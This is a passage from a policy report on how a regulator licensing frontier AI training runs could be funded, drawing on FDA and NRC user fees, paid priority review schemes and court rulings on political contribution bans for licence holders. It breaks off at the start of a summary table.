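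Faster decisions also do a lot of good because patients get useful drugs sooner. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that PDUFA's faster approvals were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to producers and consumers together, which they converted to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs that manufacturers later withdrew led to the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. They reached this extreme upper limit by attributing every such withdrawal to PDUFA and assuming that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. The lowest estimate of the gain is still two and a half times this limit.

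These findings are compatible, because PDUFA could have done more good than harm overall even if its deadlines let through some drugs that needed another month of review. The estimate of the gains covers the extra reviewers and the deadlines together, so it doesn't isolate how much of the speed came from the deadlines. If most of the speed came from the reviewers, looser deadlines would have kept most of the benefit with fewer mistakes.

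The balance would probably be worse for training licences. Speeding up a good drug helps people who are ill now, whereas speeding up a training run mainly helps its developer get ahead of competitors, and the public benefits are harder to count. Mistakes are also harder to reverse, because a manufacturer can stop selling a drug but nobody can recall a model's weights after a thief has copied them.

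The proposed PDUFA agreement includes a discretionary one-time extension of the target date, according to Arnold & Porter. This seems worth borrowing for AI licensing, because an officer with one serious doubt left on the last day could extend the deadline instead of approving, refusing or missing the target. The regulator should have to give written reasons for any extension.

### Hourly bills for reactors

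The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $971.5 million, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Congress excludes $152.6 million of activities from fee recovery, and the agency must collect approximately 100% of the rest, which came to $818.8 million after small billing adjustments. The NRC expected $188.2 million from service fees, which pay for work on a particular company's applications and inspections, and $630.6 million from annual fees on licence holders.

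Most service fees depend on an hourly rate, which is now $337. The agency calculates the rate by dividing its $788.9 million budget for direct staff, support and overheads by the number of hours its direct staff can spend on regulatory work, which is about 2.34 million (1,582.1 posts at 1,481 hours each). Direct staff salaries and benefits account for less than half of the rate, and the rest pays for support, management and other overheads.

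The rate rose from $318 the year before, mainly because the agency lost staff. Its budget for these items fell by 3.3%, but the number of hours fell faster, so each remaining hour had to cover more overhead. An AI regulator that lost engineers to industry could likewise charge more for a slower service.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 created a reduced hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants, now $154, which covers only the salaries and benefits of direct staff in the reactor safety programme. Other licence holders don't make up the difference, because Congress excluded the overheads left out of this rate from the costs that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover. Taxpayers cover the exclusion, worth $19.4 million in 2026, and the exemption for non-profit educational institutions, worth $13.7 million. An AI law could subsidise universities and start-ups in the same way without raising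 anyone else's fees.

The NRC's published fee limits for a construction permit at the two rates are consistent with a bill for 45,500 staff hours and $3 million of outside contracts.

| | Standard rate | Reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | $337 | $154 |
| 45,500 hours of staff time | $15,333,500 | $7,007,000 |
| Contracts | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Total | $18,333,500 | $10,007,000 |

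This is the work of about 31 people for a year. The applicant owes for the hours whether or not it gets the permit.

Regulators don't need to track the hours spent on each small, routine application. For many licences to use radioactive materials, the NRC charges a flat fee equal to the average number of staff hours multiplied by its hourly rate. A company that uses radioactive sources to inspect pipes or welds at up to five sites pays $12,300, or about 36 hours' work. The NRC checks the averages every two years. An AI regulator could do the same once it had reviewed enough training runs to know how many hours a typical review takes, but any average would be a guess at the start.

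Charging by the hour can also discourage companies from asking for advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore doesn't bill for the first general meetings with an applicant, but it must charge once the talks become technical. For AI, it would be worth extending the free period so that a developer that notices something worrying while planning a training run can call the regulator without being billed.

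### Whether hourly billing rewards slow work

An agency that bills by the hour seems to gain from every extra question it asks. If NRC staff spend another 1,000 hours on a standard application, the applicant owes another $337,000.

But the agency's budget fixes the total it must recover, so extra service fees reduce the annual fees it needs from existing licence holders rather than increasing that total. The opposite happened in 2026, when expected service fees fell by $17.2 million and the amount to be raised through annual fees rose by $27.2 million. An extra $337,000 from one applicant, spread over 95 operating reactors, would save each reactor about $3,500.

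Hourly billing therefore mostly changes who pays. It gives existing reactor owners a small interest in long reviews of newcomers, and it may help a busy department justify its staff the following year. Both incentives are weaker than a bonus for slow work. They would be stronger under an AI law that let the regulator keep and spend whatever it billed, so a drafter who chooses hourly billing should also fix the total the regulator can keep and spend.

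President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 required the NRC to set deadlines and enforce them with limits on its fees. The limits took effect on 1 October 2026. The agency can set a lower limit for an individual application, and may raise it only for "applicant failure", such as a request to pause the review. If the agency goes over the limit for any other reason, neither the applicant nor the other licence holders pay for the extra hours.

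The limit reverses the incentive once a review exceeds it. In the example above, an advanced reactor review that took 50,000 hours instead of 45,500 would leave the agency with $693,000 of staff time that it couldn't bill. Some companies and other commenters warned that staff might avoid work likely to exceed a limit, and that applicants might stall. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed. It expects the limits to make staff identify important safety issues early, says it doesn't plan to exceed them, and promises to finish any review that does.

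Nobody can test these predictions yet, but the worry is reasonable because a capped hourly bill acts like the FDA's fixed fee once the review reaches the cap. The NRC also plans a separate rule with fixed deadlines, and has said it would stop charging after a deadline passed unless the applicant caused the delay. The cap and the deadline would then each give the NRC a financial reason to finish quickly.

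Individual limits also let an official save a company millions of dollars by setting a low limit or deciding that a delay wasn't the applicant's fault. The NRC promises a consistent method and guidance on applicant failure, and a company can dispute its limit, but it would never dispute one that was too low. An AI regulator that used individual limits should publish each one with the hours it was based on, so that competitors could object.

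The fee would hardly matter to frontier developers under either system. Suppose a developer has reserved 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. One idle week costs it $33.6 million, which would pay for nearly 100,000 hours of review at the NRC's standard rate. Such a developer would willingly pay for more reviewers and would focus on influencing the deadline instead. If a payment rule is meant to keep money from influencing the decision, the rules on who can set, shorten or extend the deadline deserve more attention than the size of the fee.

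### Too few payers

The fixed fee totals at the FDA and the NRC protect the agencies partly because many payers share the cost. Each reactor pays about 1% of the annual fees for its class. The Palisades plant in Michigan rejoined the class in 2026. If it had stayed out and the total had not changed, the other 94 reactors would each have paid about $60,000 more than the $5.55 million fee.

Suppose five frontier developers share the cost of a $100 million AI regulator equally.

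| Developers left | Share of the budget each pays | Annual fee each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | $20 million |
| 4 | 25% | $25 million |
| 3 | 33% | $33.3 million |

As in the New York example, the developers who stay cover the whole cost. Congress has limited the annual fee for a reactor, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, which is about 18% above the present fee. If the total collected stayed the same, 14 reactors could close before the fee exceeded that limit. With the same limit, the AI fee would exceed it when the first developer left. The regulator would then have to cut staff or ask Congress for money, and its managers would know this when they considered refusing a licence to a company that had talked about moving abroad.

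Late payment can cause trouble even when no company leaves. Congress renewed the drug fees on the last day of September 2022, just before the new fiscal year began. The FDA had to plead with companies to pay as soon as possible and used some of its reserves, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*, though most of the money arrived. No regulator should have to ask a favour of a company whose application it is reviewing, and an agency with five payers would have to ask people it dealt with every week.

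Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work only where there are few enough firms for a regulator to identify who is developing what and observe their tests, though they say this is unproven. The small number of frontier developers would make a licence easier to enforce, but it would also make the licensing regime's funding easier to disrupt.

A reserve would help the regulator cover the loss of a developer's fees. In the example, a $50 million reserve would replace a departed developer's $20 million a year for two and a half years, which is long enough for Congress to act. The law could also require developers to pay the annual levy in advance and to keep paying it for a year or two after they stop training frontier models. These measures wouldn't help much if the whole industry opposed the regulator at once.

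### Congress's control of the budget and the case for taxes

Defenders of user fees reply that the payer does not control the money. Companies owe the fees by law, so a drug company can't stop paying because it dislikes a decision. Congress decides what the agency may spend. One older spending proposal in FDA's *Budget Exhibits* would have given the agency about $4.76 billion and specified that $865.7 million of it, or 18%, should come from prescription drug fees. Congress also sets the NRC's budget, and the NRC's fees are based on that budget.

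This is a good reply to the idea that a regulator works for whoever pays its fees. It is less convincing about the PDUFA negotiations, in which companies help decide how the FDA uses their fees. Congress could rewrite the agreement, but if it failed to pass a law by the end of September 2027, the FDA would lose its authority to collect most of the money for drug review. That gives legislators a strong reason to accept a package that the industry already supports. If a training licence used the same method, a handful of developers would negotiate staffing and deadlines with the agency deciding their applications.

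Congress could avoid this by setting the fees and deadlines itself and making them permanent, with a review every few years that did not put the funding at risk. The industry would still lobby. The NRC's licence holders have a permanent obligation to pay, and they still complained about the size of the agency's budget during the 2026 fee rulemaking.

One argument for general taxation is that a careful review protects the public as well as giving the applicant a licence, and the public benefits most when the regulator refuses something dangerous. Taxpayers fund the police for a similar reason. Tax funding would also leave the agency freer to spend money where the risk is. In PDUFA's first ten years, the FDA could not use the fees to monitor the safety of drugs already on the market, so the fees funded the work that companies most wanted done quickly. An AI regulator with the same restriction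 might have plenty of people to read applications but too few to check what a model did during training.

The cost would not be a serious obstacle. A regulator with a $100 million annual budget would cost about 30 cents per person in the United States each year.

One argument for fees is that frontier developers, rather than taxpayers, should pay for the regulator because they create the need for it and can easily afford it. Another is reliability, since taxpayers funded the slow drug reviews that led Congress to introduce fees. However, fees don't guarantee a steady income. The NRC lowered its estimate of service fees for 2026 partly because of a government shutdown.

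A training licence could charge developers without making the regulator depend on their fees. Developers would pay the Treasury a fixed application fee and an annual levy, and Congress would set the regulator's budget for several years at a time, regardless of how much those payments raised. The regulator would then lose no money if it refused a licence or a developer left the country. Developers could still lobby Congress for a smaller regulator.

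## Paying for a faster decision

A developer with idle chips would pay to move up the queue for a training licence. Applicants to several American agencies can already get an earlier decision in exchange for money or something else of value.

| Scheme | Price | Time bought | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium processing of immigration petitions | $1,780 to $2,965 | An answer within 15 to 45 business days | Anyone filing an eligible request |
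| Paid environmental review | 125% of the expected cost | Half the usual deadline | The sponsor of a project that needs a review |
| Tradable FDA voucher | $180 million to $205 million in recent sales | A target of six months instead of ten | A drug company that earns or buys one |
| FDA Commissioner's voucher | No posted fee, but the drug must serve a national priority | A target of one to two months | Companies that the FDA selects |

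None of the four officially changes the test an applicant must pass, but they protect that test in different ways.

### Premium processing of immigration petitions

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides petitions for foreign workers, has sold faster decisions since 2001. It originally charged $1,000 on top of the ordinary filing fee. Since 1 March 2026 it has charged $2,965 for most work petitions and $1,780 for petitions for some temporary and religious workers, according to USCIS's *Adjustment to Premium Processing Fees* (2026).

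Under the regulation in eCFR's *Premium processing service*, paying the fee gets most work petitions an answer within 15 business days. The limit is 30 business days for work permits and some changes of visa status, and 45 for certain executives and people whose work serves the national interest. The answer can be an approval, a denial, a notice of intent to deny, or a request for more evidence. If USCIS misses the deadline, it refunds the fee and keeps working on the case, unless it has opened a fraud investigation.

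These terms reward USCIS for deciding quickly but not for approving, because it keeps the $2,965 after a denial too. An officer short of time can also ask for more evidence, which stops the clock until the applicant replies and then starts a full new period. This is a much safer way to meet a deadline than a hasty approval, but it makes the agency's record look better than it is. USCIS expects about 355 refunds a year on 419,161 requests, fewer than one in a thousand, but these figures don't show how many applicants got a decision and how many got a request for more evidence.

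Applicants don't have to explain why they are in a hurry, and USCIS can't waive the premium processing fee. It offers a separate, free expedited service in limited emergencies (Vais-Ottosen, 2026, *USCIS Premium Processing Fees Will Increase on March 1, 2026*). In fiscal year 2024, 45% of petitioners in the executive and national interest categories bought premium processing, as did 15% of people changing to student or exchange visitor status.

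The fees have become important to the agency's budget. In May 2020 USCIS said it would have to furlough more than 13,000 employees without a $1.2 billion bailout. FAS's *Congress Just Authorized USCIS to Raise Over $1 Billion in Fees* attributes the shortfall to earlier management and policy choices as well as the pandemic. Congress refused the bailout but instead let the agency sell premium processing to more people at higher prices. At current rates, those 419,161 requests would bring in about $1.2 billion a year. USCIS can spend the premium fees on backlogs and ordinary cases.

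But USCIS can sell faster decisions only while its ordinary service is slow, so it would lose much of this income if it cleared its backlog. Congress anticipated part of this problem and directed that expanding premium processing should not lengthen other applicants' waits. USCIS postponed premium processing for some categories until fiscal year 2025 because it might not yet have enough premium revenue to cover the work without slowing other cases (USCIS 2022). It can also suspend premium processing when it can't meet the deadlines.

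### Environmental review at 125% of cost

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. The study is either an environmental assessment or a longer environmental impact statement. Since July 2025, that year's budget law has let a project's sponsor pay for a shorter deadline.

The sponsor sends a description of the project to the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, and says whether it will prepare the study itself. CEQ then has 15 days to state the fee. According to CEQ's *Section 112 of NEPA*, an assessment is due 180 days after payment, and an impact statement is due one year after the notice that begins it. The ordinary limits are one year for an assessment and two years for an impact statement (Holland & Knight, 2025).

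The U.S. Code sets the fee at 125% of the anticipated cost of preparing the study. If an impact statement would cost the government $2 million, the sponsor pays $2.5 million. If the sponsor writes the statement and supervising it would cost the government $200,000, the fee falls to $250,000. A training licence should not copy this discount, because it would encourage developers to write their own safety evidence.

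The formula does have the advantage that the price depends on the government's work rather than the sponsor's wealth. A sponsor with $10 billion at stake pays the same as one with $100 million at stake if their reviews cost the same, and officials can't raise the price because an applicant is desperate.

The courts are the main protection against a rushed study, and the Senate nearly removed it. ENR's *Senate Committee Advances Budget With Fast-Tracked NEPA Option* reports that the June 2025 text would have shielded paid reviews from judicial review, with some exceptions. Allen Matkins reports that the sponsors dropped this clause after the Senate Parliamentarian ruled that it did not qualify for a budget bill. Under the clause, a developer could have paid for a faster study that was almost impossible to challenge in court, even if it was flawed.

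The fee also saves less time than it seems to. Hale points out in *ECT's NEPA Watch* that it does not speed up other federal permissions, such as those concerning wetlands or endangered species. A sponsor may therefore get its study early and still have to wait. According to Holland & Knight, the council also expects sponsors to coordinate with the government before they ask to pay. No deadline applies at that stage, and a sponsor with good connections may get more attention.

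### Vouchers that drug companies can sell

When the FDA approves a drug for a rare childhood disease, it can give the manufacturer a priority review voucher. The company can use the voucher for a different drug or sell it to another company. The FDA aims to decide on the drug submitted with the voucher in six months instead of ten, but the drug must pass the same test of safety and effectiveness.

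Recent prices for priority review vouchers have been high. In January 2026 Jazz Pharmaceuticals disclosed a $200 million sale, the highest price in almost a decade according to BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M*. The following month Cyprium Therapeutics agreed to sell a voucher for $205 million and give 20% of the proceeds to a federal institute for child health research (RARE Daily's *Cyprium to Sell PRV for $205 Million* (2026)). In April Rocket Pharmaceuticals sold one for $180 million.

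Congress had let the programme lapse in late 2024, though the FDA still awarded some vouchers afterwards, including the one Jazz sold. A spending law signed on 3 February 2026 restored the programme, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026). It now runs until at least 2029, but the prospect of more vouchers has not pushed their price below $150 million, as BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) reports.

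A price of $180 million for a decision four months sooner is about $1.5 million a day. The $180 million is also 39 times the FDA's fee for reviewing a full drug application, so the value of finishing a review early has little to do with what the review costs. The sale price goes to the company that earned the voucher, so it doesn't pay for more reviewers. Companies need vouchers mainly for drugs that would not qualify for priority review on their merits.

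Congress accepts this because the vouchers reward research into diseases with too few patients to make a drug profitable. An AI regulator could similarly reward a developer for publishing valuable safety research with faster review of a later training run. It should not make the reward tradable, because a developer with a poor safety record could then buy one. Jazz and Rocket did not name the buyers when they sold their vouchers, so the public might not learn who bought a tradable AI reward either.

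### Vouchers that the FDA awards at its discretion

In June 2025 the FDA commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, announced a different kind of voucher. A company can't buy or sell a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, and the FDA decides who gets one. The drug must serve at least one of five priorities listed in FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*:

- responding to a public health crisis;
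- providing an innovative breakthrough therapy;
- meeting a large unmet medical need;
- moving drug development or manufacturing to the United States;
- making treatment more affordable.

Affordability was a late addition to the FDA's criteria. When applications opened in July 2025, the agency said it would favour companies that committed to lower prices or to moving production to the United States, according to BioSpace's *FDA Opens Pilot Run of Commissioner Voucher Program*. A company can therefore offer a price cut in return for a faster decision. Patients may benefit, and no official personally receives money, but the size of a discount has no bearing on whether a drug is safe. The FDA also hasn't published how much priority a given price cut earns. Its fact sheet lists expected health impact, readiness, staffing and known risks as well, without explaining how much each one counts, so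 a company offering a 10% price cut can't tell whether a competitor offering 20% will go ahead of it.

The White House's priorities can also affect who gets a voucher. In April 2026, after an executive order on treatments for serious mental illness, the FDA gave vouchers to three developers of psychedelic treatments, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

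Under the pilot, the FDA aims to finish a review in one to two months, compared with the usual 10 to 12 months from submission. Some approvals have been quick. The FDA awarded the first vouchers on 16 October 2025 and announced the first approval on 9 December, at most 54 days after that drug received its voucher. But the agency's public list gives no submission dates, so it is hard to tell how often reviews met the target. The target also excludes a pre-submission period, which the FDA's *FAQs* describe as about 60 days. With that period included, the planned process takes three to four months.

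Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS's *DIA* reported. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, said the programme was "shrouded in secrecy", according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. Industry groups also asked for more transparency.

The FDA replies that the ordinary scientific teams review every application and the usual centre decides. A council discusses part of the application with the team, but the council's recommendation is not binding. The agency adds that a voucher does not make approval more likely and that the deadlines are flexible.

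This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the approval test has changed. It is a weaker answer to the concern about pressure on reviewers, who know that the agency's leaders have called the drug a national priority and who must discuss any extension with the programme's leadership. It does not address the complaint about how the FDA picks the winners.

Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In mid-November Reuters reported, citing six anonymous sources, that the agency had shelved the programme and that the council of political appointees had become inactive. The FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs that had received vouchers. An FDA spokesperson said work on the pilot was continuing, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*.

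The nine products still in the programme may now return to the standard timetable. One belongs to Compass Pathways, which had completed its application three days before the report and expected a faster review. A new commissioner can slow down reviews when the promise of speed is discretionary, whereas USCIS at least refunds applicants who don't get a timely answer.

### Who waits when somebody pays

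Suppose an agency has one review team, which needs ten days for each application. Companies A, B, C, D and E apply on the same morning, and the agency takes them in alphabetical order. E then pays a priority fee. The agency can either just move E to the front or also use the money to hire a second team.

| Company | Day of decision, no priority fee | E pays, one team | E pays, two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
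| A | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| E | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Total days waited | 150 | 150 | 90 |

With one team, E gets a decision 40 days sooner and the other four each wait ten days longer, so the fee doesn't reduce the total wait. With two teams, nobody waits longer than before, and C and D also get their decisions ten days sooner.

A fee that only reorders the queue can still be worthwhile if delay is much more expensive for E than for the others. If a day costs E $1 million and each of the others $100,000, moving E to the front saves it $40 million and costs the others a total of $4 million. This is a good economic argument for priority fees, but the fee goes to the government and the other four get no compensation. A company's offer also depends on how much money it has. A university training a model for medical research might offer very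 little for an earlier decision that would greatly help patients.

Paying for a faster decision gives no company an advantage if they all do it. If all five companies pay and the agency still has one team, it will again handle their applications in alphabetical order, and each company will have paid an extra fee.

The case for a priority fee depends heavily on whether the agency can use the money to add reviewers. USCIS can train more officers for routine petitions, but an AI regulator would find it much harder to hire engineers. Until it did, the fee would only move those who paid it ahead of everyone else, even if the statute reserved every dollar for new staff.

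Paid deadlines also put pressure on officials to finish. The studies of drug approvals found signs that target dates can make decisions worse even without a refund at stake. Having to refund a missed deadline's fee adds to the pressure, slightly if the fee is $2,965 and considerably if it is $5 million. An officer who still had doubts on the last day would know that another week of testing would cost the agency $5 million. If a training licence had a refundable priority fee, the regulator should be able to keep the money after a refusal or a justified request for more evidence, as USCIS does.

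### What a month is worth to an AI developer

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, or about $178 million a day. Most of that revenue would continue during a licence review because customers would keep using existing models. If the review delayed only a tenth of it, each day of review would delay $17.8 million, and a decision 30 days sooner would be worth about $534 million.

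The tenth is an assumption, so it is worth trying smaller shares.

| Share of revenue delayed | Per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.8 million | $53 million |
| 5% | $8.9 million | $267 million |
| 10% | $17.8 million | $534 million |

These figures probably overstate the gain in profit, since serving customers costs money and some of the sales would only come later. For a licence granted before training, the revenue would also be months away. But the developer would have another reason to pay, because thirty idle days for the 100,000 reserved chips in the earlier example would cost $144 million regardless of sales.

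A fee based on the cost of review would be small by comparison. Reviewing a reactor construction permit costs about $18.3 million at the NRC's standard rate. Even if reviewing a training run took as much work, the 125% formula would give a fee of $22.9 million, or about 4% of $534 million. Every large developer would buy priority at that price, so none would get ahead of the others.

The regulator could charge far more, but this would shut out smaller applicants. Again assuming a tenth, a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would gain about $411,000 from a decision 30 days sooner. A $5 million priority fee would be less than 1% of the large developer's gain but 12 times the start-up's. The start-up would wait behind every large competitor that filed in the meantime, even though a long delay might harm it more because it could run out of money. A discount for small companies would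 help only if the regulator had enough staff to review their applications quickly too.

High prices would also raise a lot of money. One $534 million payment would cover the regulator's $100 million annual budget in the earlier example for more than five years. If the regulator kept the money, it would have a strong reason to leave the ordinary queue slow. Sending the money to the Treasury would give Congress and the White House that reason instead.

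In a race between developers, much of the value of speed comes from beating a competitor. Suppose two developers plan similar models and expect decisions on the same day. If one pays to start 30 days earlier, it may take customers from the other, which then has to pay as well. Once both have paid, neither has a lead, and the regulator has less time to examine either run. The public gains very little, because each company was mostly paying for an advantage over the other. The fee would also encourage the hurried development that a licence is partly meant to restrain.

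For these reasons, a training licence should not have a priority fee at first. It would be better to charge every frontier developer enough to staff a single queue properly, and to set a minimum review period that no payment could shorten. The regulator could still expedite an application without charge on published safety grounds, for example when a developer needed to retrain a model to remove a dangerous flaw. If Congress later allowed a priority fee, the regulator should publish the waiting times of applicants who had not paid it and stop selling priority if those times grew.

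## Bans on political contributions by licence holders

Even if a developer can't pay the regulator for a faster decision, it can still give money to the politicians who appoint the regulator's leaders and set its budget. Bribery law seldom covers such gifts, so some governments ban political contributions by licence holders, and often by applicants too. American courts have upheld some of these bans and struck down others.

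Federal law already forbids corporations from giving their own money to federal candidates. But a corporation can set up a political action committee (PAC), which raises money from the corporation's staff and shareholders and gives it to candidates. Its executives can also give as individuals, up to $3,500 per candidate per election in the 2026 campaign. A ban attached to a training licence would therefore mainly affect executives, large shareholders and the company's PAC.

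### What the government has to prove

The First Amendment protects political contributions, though less strongly than it protects a person's own political spending. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), courts have let the government restrict contributions if it has a sufficiently important reason and the rule is "closely drawn" to serve that reason. A complete ban faces the same test as a limit. Either kind of rule doesn't have to be the least restrictive one that would work, but its scope must be in proportion to the problem.

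Courts allow restrictions on the general public's political contributions only to prevent an exchange of money for official favours, or the appearance of one. *Pasquale Deon, Sr. v. David Barasch* (2020), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, explains that reducing donors' influence or access isn't a sufficient reason. Congress therefore couldn't ban AI developers' contributions just because it wanted them to have less say over AI policy. It would have to show a real risk that a contribution could buy a licence.

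### Casinos in New Jersey, Louisiana and Pennsylvania

New Jersey forbids its casino industry to contribute to candidates. A state appeals court upheld the ban in *Petition of Soto* (1989) and found no workable alternative that would prevent corruption or its appearance. The law firm Duane Morris points out that the ban applies to "casino key employees" but not to individuals who own part of a company that owns a casino.

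Louisiana copied New Jersey's approach in 1996, after a troubled introduction of riverboat casinos. Its ban covers casino operators, suppliers of gambling machines, their officers and key employees, anyone who owns more than 10% of such a company, and the spouses of all these people. It makes no exception for small contributions. In 1999 the Louisiana Supreme Court struck down the part that applied to video poker companies, by four votes to three, in *Penn v. State Ex Rel. Foster*.

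Three years later, the same court upheld the ban for casinos. In *Casino Ass'n of La. v. State Ex Rel. Foster* (2002), the Louisiana Supreme Court relied on evidence that the public associated gambling with corrupt politics, and that nine states, including Louisiana, had prosecuted officials in gambling cases in the previous ten years. It also noted that anyone could apply to run video poker, while the state allowed only one land-based casino and 15 riverboats. Losing so few donors would hardly affect a candidate's ability to run a campaign. The casinos could still spend as much as they liked on their own advertisements for or against candidates.

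Three justices dissented. Chief Justice Calogero objected that a complete ban prevents even the symbolic act of giving a few dollars, which a contribution limit would allow.

The ban was still in force in November 2025, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Louisiana casinos prohibited from campaign contributions, sportsbooks permitted, ethics panel confirms*, but it might not survive a new challenge. The statute's stated purpose is to prevent "influence and the appearance of influence", and the court defended that purpose partly by citing an older Supreme Court opinion about politicians who are too compliant with large donors. The Third Circuit considers that part of the opinion no longer good law.

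Pennsylvania's ban on political contributions by the casino industry failed twice. The 2004 law that legalised casinos prohibited all contributions by people in the industry, but gave the danger of "large" contributions as its reason. In *DePaul v. Commonwealth* (2009), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the ban violated the state constitution, because a concern about large contributions could not justify prohibiting all of them. Legislators then kept the ban and changed its statement of purpose to cover "all types" of contribution, though they could have fixed the problem by allowing small ones.

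Two casino investors then sued in federal court. Pasquale Deon, a shareholder in the company that owned 90% of a casino, had given regularly to candidates from 1978 until the ban began. Maggie Hardy Magerko was the beneficiary of a trust that owned a resort company with a casino subsidiary. If either gave one dollar to a candidate for any public office in Pennsylvania, the penalty was a fine of at least $100,000 and a suspended licence. The ban also covered companies with gambling licences in other states, and its rules on trusts could apply to a child beneficiary.

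The Third Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to strike the ban down. Pennsylvania had relied on the records of corruption in the New Jersey and Louisiana cases and on what it called common sense. But of the 25 states with commercial casinos, 19 had no special contribution rules for the industry, and only Louisiana, Massachusetts and New Jersey had a ban as broad as Pennsylvania's. Pennsylvania never explained why its situation was more like that of those three states than that of the 19 without special rules. The court found that the state hadn't provided enough evidence to judge whether its ban was proportionate, but did not rule out that such a ban could be constitutional.

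Louisiana's ban survived without an exemption for small gifts, so the lack of one can't by itself explain these results. It counted against Pennsylvania because the state couldn't show why it needed to forbid a one-dollar gift by somebody with a distant financial interest. A broader ban needs stronger evidence, and Pennsylvania's ban was broader than New Jersey's but supported by weaker evidence than Louisiana's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that the trial judge suggested narrowing the list of people covered or limiting their total contributions instead of banning them.

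A reasonable objection to this approach is that a state that acts early to prevent corruption will have few scandals of its own to show a judge. Pennsylvania had looked at other states' experience and tried to keep corruption out of a new industry from the start, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Deon v. Barasch*, a summary by a group that supported the ban in court. Congress would have the same difficulty with training licences, and it also couldn't point to another country or state where developers had bribed somebody to get one.

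### Federal contractors

The federal government has much stronger evidence to support its ban on contributions by contractors. In the 1930s, Democratic Party agents visited government contractors, reminded them how much government business they had received, and told them to buy a proportionate number of souvenir convention books at $250 each. Congress responded in 1940 by banning contributions from anyone negotiating or performing a federal contract.

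In *Wagner v. Federal Election Commission* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. The three plaintiffs were individual contractors, and the ruling covers only contributions by such contractors to federal candidates and parties.

The court reviewed more than a century of scandals, including that of Randy Cunningham, a congressman who pleaded guilty in 2005 to taking millions of dollars in bribes to influence defence contracts. It also counted at least 17 states that limited or prohibited contributions by some contractors or licensees. In contracting, the judges said, there is "a very specific *quo*" that a donor might want, which makes a contribution look like payment for it even when it isn't.

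The contractor ban also protects companies from officials who might pressure them to give. A consultant told the Senate's Watergate committee that he had been made to feel his future contracts depended on contributing to President Nixon's re-election. A developer with a training application pending would be just as easy to pressure, since it could lose much more from a delay than from a contribution.

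A training licence is at least as specific a reward as a contract, and much of this reasoning therefore applies to it. But the D.C. Circuit also said that the government deserves extra deference when it regulates people who work for it. An AI developer would be asking for permission to run its own business with its own money, and would probably get more protection than a contractor would. The trial judge in the Pennsylvania case found that the state hadn't shown a need comparable to that in contracting or lobbying.

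### The two-year time-out for bond dealers

Cities and states borrow money by issuing bonds, and they pay securities dealers to sell them. Under Rule G-37, if a dealer or one of its municipal finance professionals contributes to an official who can influence the choice of dealer, the dealer may not do paid bond business with that official's government for two years. A professional can give up to $250 per election to a candidate he or she is entitled to vote for without triggering the ban.

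The regulator doesn't have to prove a bargain, or even that the donor meant to influence anyone. Suppose a dealer earns $400,000 a year in fees from a city, and one of its bankers gives the mayor $1,000. The dealer loses $800,000 in fees over the next two years, whatever the banker intended.

William Blount, a bond dealer and chairman of the Alabama Democratic Party, challenged the rule, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion. In *Blount v. SEC* (1995) the D.C. Circuit upheld it, partly because it restricted a narrow range of activities for a relatively short time. The court said that "no smoking gun is needed" where a conflict of interest is obvious, secrecy is likely and the rule is meant to prevent harm. The D.C. Circuit (2019) upheld a "functionally identical" rule, Rule 2030, against a challenge involving the New York Republican Party.

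A contribution ban has to define who counts as the giver and the recipient, even if it requires no proof of a bargain. In one Louisiana case, a bond firm's owner directed contributions to officials through two affiliated companies. Some of the officials sat on the state commission that approves bond issues, and within two years the commission approved 21 issues on which the firm worked, according to FINRA, which polices securities dealers. A hearing panel dismissed the charges in November 2004, and the enforcement staff appealed. A rule for training licences should specify whether it covers gifts by affiliates and gifts to officials who must approve decisions made by others.

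### Medical cannabis in Illinois

In 2013 Illinois legalised medical cannabis and banned political contributions by the companies licensed to grow or sell it. Libertarian candidates challenged the ban because it also stopped them from accepting these contributions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois struck down the ban in *Ball et al v. Madigan et al* (2017).

The state argued that cannabis companies would want political favours because they needed officials to renew a limited number of permits. According to Courthouse News, Judge John Lee found no evidence that these companies posed a greater risk of corruption than other donors, including those in industries with similar licences. He said the First Amendment doesn't let the government restrict contributions selectively in a way that discriminates by content or viewpoint. *Regulated Industry Contribution Bans at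 Issue in Illinois Fight Over Marijuana Money* (2017), a law firm's newsletter, reported that the state appealed.

*Ball* is only a trial court's decision, but it is a serious warning for contribution bans on holders of training licences. Illinois defended its ban by pointing to the need for a valuable permit, and the court found that insufficient without evidence.

| Ban | People covered | Small gifts | Evidence | Result |
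|---|---|---|---|---|
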